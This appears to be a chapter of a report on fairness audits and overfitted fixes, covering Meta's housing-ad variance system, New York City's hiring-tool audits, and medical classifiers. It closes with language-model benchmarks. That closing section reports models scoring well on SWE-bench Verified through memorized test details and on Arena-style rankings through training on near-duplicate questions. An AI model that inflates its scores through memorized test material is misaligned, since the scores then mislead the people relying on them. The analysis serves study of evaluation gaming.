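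In one example, the researchers measured how often the model missed fluid around the lungs in women. The rate fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, and rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 2.3 points to 1.0, mostly because the worse-served groups did better. But Black patients made up only 7% of the Stanford data, so the results for them are less certain. The researchers had also tuned the repair to reduce all three gaps, so they showed that it carried over to another hospital but did not test whether it would carry over to a group left out of the tuning.

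In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier repair that added artificial X-rays to the training data. On images from a different institution, the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6% and average accuracy improved. The race gap had also shrunk on the original hospital's images, but the researchers could not check whether it shrank on the outside images, because that dataset did not record patients' race.

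## Meta's housing advertisements: a repair built to a legal metric

In those experiments, researchers could choose what to measure after a repair. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed how it delivers housing advertisements, a legal settlement had already set the measure. Meta agreed in 2022 to bring the audience for each ad closer to a target mix of sexes and races. An official reviewer has confirmed that Meta met the numerical targets, and outside researchers have tested how else the ads changed.

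### How a neutral ad reaches a skewed audience

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses a budget and a target audience, such as all adults in Chicago. Meta decides which of those adults see the ad. Whenever it has a space to fill on someone's screen, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person, and the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

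The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf.

A small difference in predicted click rates can greatly change who sees an ad. Suppose the landlord's bid is $2 and the quality score is 0.01. If Meta predicts that a man has a 3% chance of clicking and a woman a 2% chance, the ad is worth 0.07 for the man and 0.05 for the woman. A rival ad worth 0.06 for both would lose the auction to the landlord's ad when the man is viewing, but win when the woman is. If every auction went this way, only men would see the landlord's ad.

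Skew can also come from outside Meta's predictions. Women may cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them, or more men may be online on a given day. To separate these causes, auditors run paired ads to the same people at the same time, such as one for a job that mostly men do and one for a job that mostly women do. Both ads face the same competitors and the same mix of people online, so if one reaches relatively more men, the cause is the delivery algorithm. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann credit this method to Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, who devised it in 2019 and used it to show that Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads was skewed by gender and race even when the advertiser targeted all groups equally.

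### The 2019 settlement on targeting

In March 2019, Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) describes the terms of that settlement. Facebook stopped offering housing advertisers any targeting option that described a group protected by the Fair Housing Act or was closely related to one. It also modified Lookalike Audience, a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience.

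Sapiezynski and colleagues later tested both tools and found that demographic bias persisted, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). If a landlord's tenants are mostly white, the users who most resemble them in other ways will probably be mostly white too. Amsterdam had the same difficulty when it left nationality out of its welfare model.

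A more basic problem was that these terms restricted what advertisers could choose, but not how Facebook distributed an ad within the chosen audience. In August 2018, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had filed its own complaint, which covered both targeting and delivery. That complaint led to the lawsuit that the Justice Department filed and settled in June 2022.

### What Meta agreed to build

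Under the 2022 settlement, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. It denied any wrongdoing but agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System, software that corrects an ad's audience while the ad is running. The Justice Department's *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms* says that if the government had judged the system inadequate, the agreement would have ended and the case would have gone to court.

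According to Meta (2023), once enough people have seen an ad, the company estimates what share of the showings went to each sex and race and compares this with the audience the advertiser selected. If the two differ, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids, then measures again, and repeats this until the ad ends. In the example above, raising the bid for the woman from $2 to $2.60 would lift the ad's total value from 0.05 to 0.062, enough to beat the rival.

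The system receives a numerical summary of the person about to see the ad and the latest measurement for the whole audience, but not the person's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustments tend to reduce the difference.

The June 2022 settlement specified the groups and the baseline but left the numerical targets for later. Meta then reported the system's test results to the government every month and worked toward proposing its own targets. Both sides therefore had a good idea of what the system could achieve before they agreed on the targets in January 2023.

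### How the metric works

The metric counts impressions, meaning individual showings of an ad. For each group, the eligible ratio is the share of impressions the group would receive if delivery matched the target audience, and the delivery ratio is the share it did receive. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women should each receive 50% of the impressions, but men receive 40% and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the baseline.

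The eligible ratio weights each user by how many ads of any kind that person saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. If a target audience had one man who saw 900 ads and three women who saw 100 each, men would make up a quarter of the people but three quarters of the baseline. The weighting is sensible insofar as heavy users give Meta more chances to show them an ad, but it makes the definition of a fair result depend on differences in screen time.

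Meta calculates the variance separately for sex and race, using four racial groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Suppose the baseline is a quarter each of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. An ad shown to equal numbers of white men and Black women, but to no white women or Black men, would have zero variance on both measures. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticizes the system for not protecting such intersectional subgroups. She also points out that it does not address disability or national origin, although the Fair Housing Act covers both and the government's complaint had included them.

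Users report their own sex, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes, and mistakes in these estimates can hide a skew. If an audience is half Black and half white but 60% of an ad's impressions go to Black users, the true variance is 10%. A method that assigns 20% of each group to the other would measure the Black share as 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, a variance of only 6%. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found the same problem in paired-ad audits, where ignoring such errors could cause an auditor to miss a real skew.

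### The targets and the reviewer

The targets specify coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. They rose in three stages during 2023, as the Justice Department (2023) told the court, and then stayed level. For race, at the 10% threshold and for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the target rose from 72.2% in April to 81.0% in December. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) compares the final targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024:

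| Group and variance threshold | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Result | Target, ads with over 1,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets. Its margin was smaller in late 2023, when Guidehouse reported coverage of 81.3% against the target of 80.1% for race. The reports for 2024 include ads that began before the reporting period, and those for 2023 do not, so the figures for the two years are not strictly comparable. The later improvement therefore may not mean that Meta kept working after it had done enough to comply.

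Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the government's consent. The settlement required it to verify every four months whether Meta had met the targets. It could request any information it needed for this, and the court could settle disputes about access. But its job did not include judging whether the metric was a good measure of discrimination or whether the system had side effects, and it received no information about what advertisers paid.

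Guidehouse's review went further than Imana and colleagues suggest when they write that the reviewer "simply computes" variance and coverage from totals that Meta supplies. Guidehouse also invented a dataset of 10 million users and 10,000 ads, had Meta run parts of its process on it, and compared the output with its own calculations. It found that the sampling of users introduced no bias, but that the results were sensitive to the confidence level required to assign someone a race. For the real ads, it recalculated coverage on the pessimistic assumption that every ad with certain data problems had failed. For ads with 300 or more impressions, coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

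These checks make an arithmetic error unlikely, but they cannot show that Meta's totals match what appeared on people's screens, because Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and saw no records of individual impressions from the real campaigns.

### Three things the terms allow

Because the metric counts impressions, showing an ad once to many people can produce the same result as showing it many times to one person. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have received equal numbers of impressions, and with an equal baseline the variance is zero. Imana and colleagues use this example to show what the terms allow, and did not observe Meta's system doing this. They recommend measuring reach instead, which is the number of different people who see an ad.

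Coverage also counts every ad above the minimum size equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Under the 81.0% target for race, 19% of ads may exceed the 10% threshold. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes impression data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. A company could leave just those ads uncorrected and still meet the target, whereas a random 19% of ads would account for only about 19% of impressions.

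The calculation assumes that housing ads vary in size about as much as political ads do. It also describes a choice that Meta could make, though there is some evidence that Meta has not done so. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that the system would operate on all housing ads, and Meta has explained that the system has fewer opportunities to correct itself when an ad has few impressions. That would make small ads more likely to fail than large ones. Guidehouse's figures fit this explanation, since coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the whole set. But the figures don't rule out selective treatment of the very largest ads, because they group all ads with more than 1,000 impressions together. Guidehouse could check for such treatment, because the data it receives from Meta includes the number of impressions for each ad.

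Finally, the terms allow leveling down. Suppose the baseline is half men and half women, but 600 men and 400 women each see an ad once, a variance of 10%. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing the ad to 100 fewer men and 100 more women, or by showing it to 200 fewer men, which wouldn't help any women. The targets don't require the total number of impressions to stay the same. Of the three weaknesses, this is the only one for which Imana and colleagues found evidence in the system's behavior.

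### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers, without access to Meta's data. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the label, so they instead advertised golf, two universities, insurance, a financial product, and a hair product that they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women.

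The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their local media market. The researchers therefore took Black voters from some markets and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received at least 1,100 impressions. Combining six ads, two attributes (race and gender) and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

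The system worked on the legal metric. It reduced variance by race from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in all 18, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system, so there was less to correct.

But with the system on, mean reach across all the pairs was 9.82% lower, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.02% higher. These are largely the same finding, because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, the cost per person has to rise by about 11%.

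The extra cost probably comes from the way the system corrects an ad. It raises bids for people the ad would otherwise not have reached and lowers them for people it would have reached easily. Meta could absorb the expense, for example by changing how it sets prices for these ads, but in these tests the advertiser paid.

The researchers looked for leveling down in the six pairs that used the hair product. In four, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on, including the group that the correction should have helped. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a corresponding gain for the other. This is an off-target effect on a metric the settlement did not cover, and Guidehouse could not have detected it from impressions alone. But six pairs for one product can't show how often it happens to housing ads.

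### How far to trust the tests

The test ads were not real housing ads. Imana and colleagues chose several of them because they expected a strong skew, so the system may have had more to correct, and at greater cost, than it would with an ad for a typical apartment. The tests also used budgets of $20, so they don't show how the system treats large advertisers.

The two versions of each ad ran on separate audiences because they would otherwise have bid against each other. This loses the main strength of the paired-ad method, because the two audiences may have attracted different competition from other advertisers, which could explain a difference within one pair. Averaging over 36 pairs should remove much of this effect, unless competition was consistently stronger on one side.

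The baseline was also an estimate, because only Meta knows the true eligible ratio. The researchers used the average result of the ads that had the system switched on, which is circular because those ads will tend to be close to their own average. They could partly check the estimate against Meta's figures for how many of the uploaded voters it had matched to accounts. Those figures implied a baseline of 43% Black and 57% white, close to the estimated 42% and 58%. This suggests that the baseline is roughly right and that the large reductions in variance by race are real.

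### Housing, credit and employment

Only housing ads were part of the settlement. Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit later in 2023, but without binding targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, again on three audiences:

| Label on the ad | Share of Black users | Approximate variance |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% | 13–18% |
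| None (system off) | 60–65% | 18–23% |

(The last column is the difference between each share and the estimated baseline of 42%.)

The ad was the same each time, so the label seems to have determined how strongly Meta corrected the audience. Meta made a strong correction where a court could enforce it but only a weak one where it had volunteered. Microsoft and Amazon showed a similar contrast between gender classification, which auditors had tested, and age estimation, which they had not. The evidence on Meta is clearer in one respect, because it applied what it described as the same system to all three categories.

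This evidence comes from a single ad run on three audiences. The system might have responded differently to a real job ad, perhaps because it learned its adjustments from ads that looked nothing like a hair product ad. But the same objection applies to the housing label, and the correction worked there. Meta could resolve the question by publishing its coverage for credit and employment ads, as Imana and colleagues recommend.

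### Meta's position and an alternative design

Meta presented the system in January 2023 as the result of more than a year's work with the government and a significant technical advance in the use of AI for personalized ads. It argued that companies could not wait for a consensus on fairness before acting. It also acknowledged several difficulties that critics later raised. It wrote that reducing variance for several attributes at once involves trade-offs, and that a system with several goals is unlikely to achieve all of them perfectly. Its open questions included which baseline to use and whether to cover groups whose membership no one can yet measure while protecting privacy.

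That statement came two years before the paired tests, so it does not address the finding on reach and cost. Meta could reasonably argue that some cost is unavoidable when an advertiser pays to reach people who are harder to win. Imana and colleagues tried to answer this argument by testing a design that splits the budget. They ran four separate $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system.

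In 36 such comparisons, splitting the budget nearly always reached more people in each measured group, at a lower cost per person. This suggests that much of the lost reach comes from Meta's design rather than from the goal of a balanced audience. Splitting the budget is also easy for advertisers to understand, whereas Meta does not tell them how its system has changed their bids.

The researchers don't present budget splitting as a finished solution. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal numbers of impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The number of campaigns also multiplies with each attribute. Covering two sexes and the settlement's four racial groups would take eight campaigns, and adding two age bands would make it 16. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to divide users itself. Meta already estimates race to measure variance, but it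 designed the current system so that the software adjusting the bids never receives an individual's race. Splitting budgets by race would probably mean giving up that safeguard, and would require Meta to sort users by the trait that the 2019 settlement stopped housing advertisers from targeting.

Meta could more simply keep its system and add a rule that an ad must receive at least as many impressions as it would have without correction. Ebadolahi, who works for the advocacy group Upturn and had feedback from two of the study's authors, proposes similar minimum standards. She would measure reach, prohibit leveling down, apply the rules to large ads as well as small ones, and give outside auditors the data they need.

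### The end of the term in 2026

The 2022 settlement bound only one company, Meta, unlike a statute such as New York City's law on hiring tools, and the parties set it to end on June 27, 2026. After that date, Meta would have to run the system, meet the targets and report to Guidehouse only if an extension, a new agreement or another legal order required it.

The legal background is also in dispute. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states accuse the federal government of trying to undermine protections against disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral unjustifiably harms one group more than others. The term most naturally describes a housing ad that the landlord aimed at everyone but the algorithm showed mostly to men. The attorneys general say that the president and federal agencies cannot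 rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that states can still bring such cases under their own civil rights laws.

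## New York City's hiring-tool audits: scope fixed by law

Unlike Meta's settlement, New York City's Local Law 144 applies to every employer that uses certain hiring software for jobs in the city. The city council passed it in 2021 and enforcement began in July 2023, making New York the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law specifies which groups and metric an audit must cover, and few employers have published anything more.

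### What an employer has to do

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio (explained below). The employer must also give candidates who live in the city 10 business days' notice before using the tool on them. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

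Most employers rent their hiring software, but the law makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that a vendor may still arrange one audit for many customers. An employer can rely on that audit if the employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The auditor must not have helped build or sell the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the city does not approve or license auditors.

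The audit compares two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. These categories come from a form that employers already file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The law requires more testing of intersectional subgroups than Amsterdam's bias test or Meta's settlement included. It does not require testing for age or disability bias.

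### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the metric is

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

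Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

The department's example audit shows why the combinations of sex and race matter. The ratio for women is 0.979 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. Only 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American women, however, and if the tool had selected eight of them instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. Partly because ratios for small groups are so unstable, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give that group's size and selection rate.

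In a hypothetical example, a tool screens 1,000 applicants, all either Black or white, and has learned to prefer résumés with a recent graduation date.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Required by the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 220 | 44% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Women | 500 | 210 | 42% | 0.95 | Yes |
| White | 600 | 264 | 44% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Black | 400 | 166 | 41.5% | 0.94 | Yes |
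| White men | 300 | 134 | 44.7% | 1.00 | Yes |
| White women | 300 | 130 | 43.3% | 0.97 | Yes |
| Black men | 200 | 86 | 43% | 0.96 | Yes |
| Black women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Under 40 | 800 | 400 | 50% | 1.00 | No |
| 40 and over | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.30 | No |

Every required ratio is about 0.90 or higher, but an applicant under 40 is more than three times as likely to get through as an older one. The audit misses this because older applicants are spread evenly across the groups it compares. The employer could leave the last two rows out of its published results and still comply with the law.

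In 2023 iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC suit over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation. But it applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit, but would not need one if it weighted them equally, even though the software would make the same errors.

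The law does not cover some uses of hiring software. Employers do not need an audit to search a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied yet. The definition of a covered tool also excludes software that transcribes video interviews. If that software makes more errors with Black speakers, as the speech-recognition products in the nurse-visit study did, the law does not require anyone to measure those errors separately.

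Nobody checks an employer's decision that it has no tool covered by the law. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with openings in New York.

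The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. An employer might use no such software, might have decided that its software is not covered, or might be hiding a bad result. The term "null compliance" refers to this uncertainty. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The sample was also largely made up of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send by email.

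Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had similar results in a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. Over 18 months, they found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. By one industry estimate, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not meet the law's definition.

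### Why an employer might withhold a bad result

The law sets no minimum ratio, so the city doesn't penalize an employer for a bad result. But publishing that result gives rejected applicants and the EEOC evidence for a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. A federal case can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine rather than publish a bad result.

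Some evidence suggests that employers have done this. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors told them that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Some thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

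In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of their audits. These results are closer than they look because a full audit has 23 ratios. If low ratios were scattered at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 40% of full audits would contain at least one. Neither study's figure describes the typical hiring tool, since employers chose which audits to publish.

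### What a good ratio can hide

The test for scoring tools uses the median even when employers use a much higher cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. Filippi and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, compared the city's metric with alternatives on theoretical examples and real recruitment data, and concluded that the city's metric cannot reliably detect bias.

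Missing data can also hide a gap in selection rates. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black and all rejected, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, and the ratio 0.6. In the researchers' similar worst-case calculations for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. The city does not let auditors estimate applicants' race, a method Meta uses for its housing ads.

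An audit can also pool applicants from several employers and several kinds of job, so an acceptable average may hide one employer's bad ratio. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

The law also does not require audits to measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. An employer could rank applicants with random numbers and have ratios close to 1 for every large group. The rule allows auditors to use "test data" when there is too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits whose applicant scores came from a random-number function. Those audits could not have detected bias in the tool. A low ratio does not prove that a tool is unlawful, because under federal law an employer may defend a selection method by showing that it is related to the job. An audit that measured job performance would help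 evaluate that defense, but it would need data on how hired applicants performed, which would provide little information about the applicants the tool rejected.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the results. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

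The 17 potential violations are unconfirmed, and one company could account for several. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.

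All 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already posted an audit. The comparison therefore measures how well the city checked those companies, but does not estimate how many others should have posted an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and review audits more rigorously. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violators beyond those named in complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations, though these steps would have done most to reach employers that publish nothing.

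The promised changes could improve the audits that employers publish, but they do not alter the law's scope. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt still wrote in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that enforcement would tighten if the department acted on the recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It does not add groups to the private employers' audits or change which tools must be audited.

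### An audit agreed with the vendor

Before the law existed, the vendor pymetrics negotiated a similar scope for an audit of its own hiring tool. It sold a service in which job applicants play 12 short games. Its models learned how 50 to 100 of a client's best employees played and looked for applicants who played similarly. The company said that it tested every model against the four-fifths rule and retrained any that failed. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues checked this claim in the summer of 2020 and described the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

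The contract set five questions for the auditors: whether the code calculated the ratio correctly, whether models used race or sex as an input, whether a client could get biased training data past the test, whether staff could release a biased model, and whether pymetrics's data cleaning distorted the results. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or the groups, and not to examine intersectional subgroups. They also did not examine whether the games measured anything useful for the job.

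pymetrics passed. The auditors could not produce a biased model that the code failed to flag. They did find that nothing in the software stopped an employee from uploading an untested model, but they judged that a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer were reasonable protection. This was a more searching examination than Local Law 144 requires, because the auditors had source code and could ask how the company prevented mistakes.

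Pymetrics, the vendor, paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, although the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The money went to Northeastern University as a grant and arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept their test methods secret from the company and retained the right to publish bad results. These safeguards did more to protect the audit's findings than to protect the choice of what to test.

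The audit left out intersectional subgroups because federal regulators did not require testing them, though pymetrics had been interested in doing so. To treat those subgroups equally, the company might have had to choose a less accurate model. According to the paper, making that choice without a regulatory requirement could invite a legal dispute. A legal standard can therefore discourage a vendor from fixing problems the standard does not cover.

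### Suing the vendor over age

Age discrimination is illegal even when an audit doesn't test for it. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The decision was procedural, and the judge did not rule on whether the software discriminates.

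Two of the three traits at issue in *Mobley v. Workday* are outside New York's required audits, and the suit is against the vendor, which the city law does not require to conduct an audit. A court can also demand internal documents that job seekers would not see in an audit summary. But a suit takes years, and someone must first suspect discrimination, which is hard for an applicant who sees only their own rejection.

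### The case for a narrow mandate

Audits are cheap because they cover a short list of groups and use one formula. Employers already sort their staff into the required categories, and many employers can share one report. Age could be added fairly easily if employers collected it. Disability is harder to add because few applicants disclose one, and a single ratio would combine people with very different needs. Wilson and colleagues say their audit succeeded partly because pymetrics had documented practices that outsiders could check objectively. This fits Raji, Xu and colleagues' argument for giving auditors a precise mandate.

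A common metric should also let job seekers and regulators compare tools, but New York has gained little of this benefit. Under the city's formula no ratio can exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. The city keeps no central collection of reports, and some employers overwrite the previous year's report with the new one. A public register and a standard format would fix much of this without widening the audits' scope.

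The European Union requires audits of large online platforms that are much broader than New York City's audits of hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on any group its civil rights law protects, but Cunningham and Witt describe no audit requirement there. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices to applicants and employees instead of audits. The two state laws may cover more people than New York City's, but they will not produce yearly figures that outsiders can check.

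### Uncovered harms or overfitted fixes?

The New York studies contain evidence of gaps in coverage and selective publication, but not of overfitted fixes. To show such a fix, a researcher would need to find a tool whose ratios by race or sex improved after an audit while its treatment of, for example, older applicants stayed the same or got worse. Gerchick and colleagues found reports for both 2023 and 2024 in only 13 cases. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones, and without version numbers the researchers could not tell whether a tool had changed.

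pymetrics comes closest, because it deliberately adjusted its models to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The auditors confirmed that this worked on the required groups, but they had no measurements by age and had agreed not to make any for intersectional subgroups. Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which repairs for one attribute often made models less fair on another, are a reason to take those measurements. They are not evidence that pymetrics' repairs had the same effect.

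## Language models and the public tests they are tuned to

New York's employers know in advance which ratios an auditor will calculate. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, are in a similar position because they compete on public benchmarks and know either the questions or what the questions are like. Most of these benchmarks rank ability and do not look for harm, so they are not audits, but they create the same incentive. An outsider publishes a company's score, customers and newspapers compare it with rivals' scores, and the company gains by raising it whether or not the product improves in any other way.

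Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no fixed dataset can measure general ability, because someone chose its particular tasks, often for convenience. A developer can therefore fit a model to those tasks without making it more capable in general, yet readers tend to treat a high score as proof of general ability.

### Answers that leak into training

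The most direct way to tune a model to a public test is to train it on the test items, deliberately or by accident. Models from three companies had partly memorized SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. In each problem, a model must repair a piece of public software, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

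A model that has been exposed to the original repair can supply a name that the tests require, even if the problem does not give it. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

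The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. This was so close to 84% that any further gain was likely to come from memorization as much as from skill, and OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

### Training on similar questions

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its items. This may be possible even on Chatbot Arena, a ranking created in 2023 whose questions change constantly. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer.

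In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 197,000 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 and found that the questions repeat more than one would expect. On average, a fifth of a month's questions duplicated or nearly duplicated others, and 7.3% of December's questions reappeared word for word in January.

To see how much a developer could gain from training on past Arena questions, the researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions. Another language model picked the winner. The researchers also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

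| Training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score hardly changed. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, but MMLU is a poor test for it. Training of this kind mostly changes how a model answers, and a multiple-choice test of knowledge would not show whether people outside the Arena also preferred the new answers. A stronger test would use open-ended questions from people who don't visit the Arena.

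LMArena, which runs the ranking, raises a different objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human votes, so a gain on it is not a gain on Chatbot Arena. However, ArenaHard results usually agree closely with the Arena's ranking.

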